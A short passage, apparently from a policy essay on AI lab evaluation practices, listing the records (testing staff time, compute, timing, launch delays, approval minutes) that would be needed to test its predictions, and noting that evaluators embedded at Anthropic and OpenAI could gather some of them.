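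Testing these predictions would require records that companies rarely publish: how much staff time and computing power go into testing each model, how long before release the tests begin, and how often a result delays a launch. Minutes showing why managers approved a test would be even more useful, particularly from early 2025. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI could collect some of these figures, if the agreed scope of their work includes them and the companies do not redact them.
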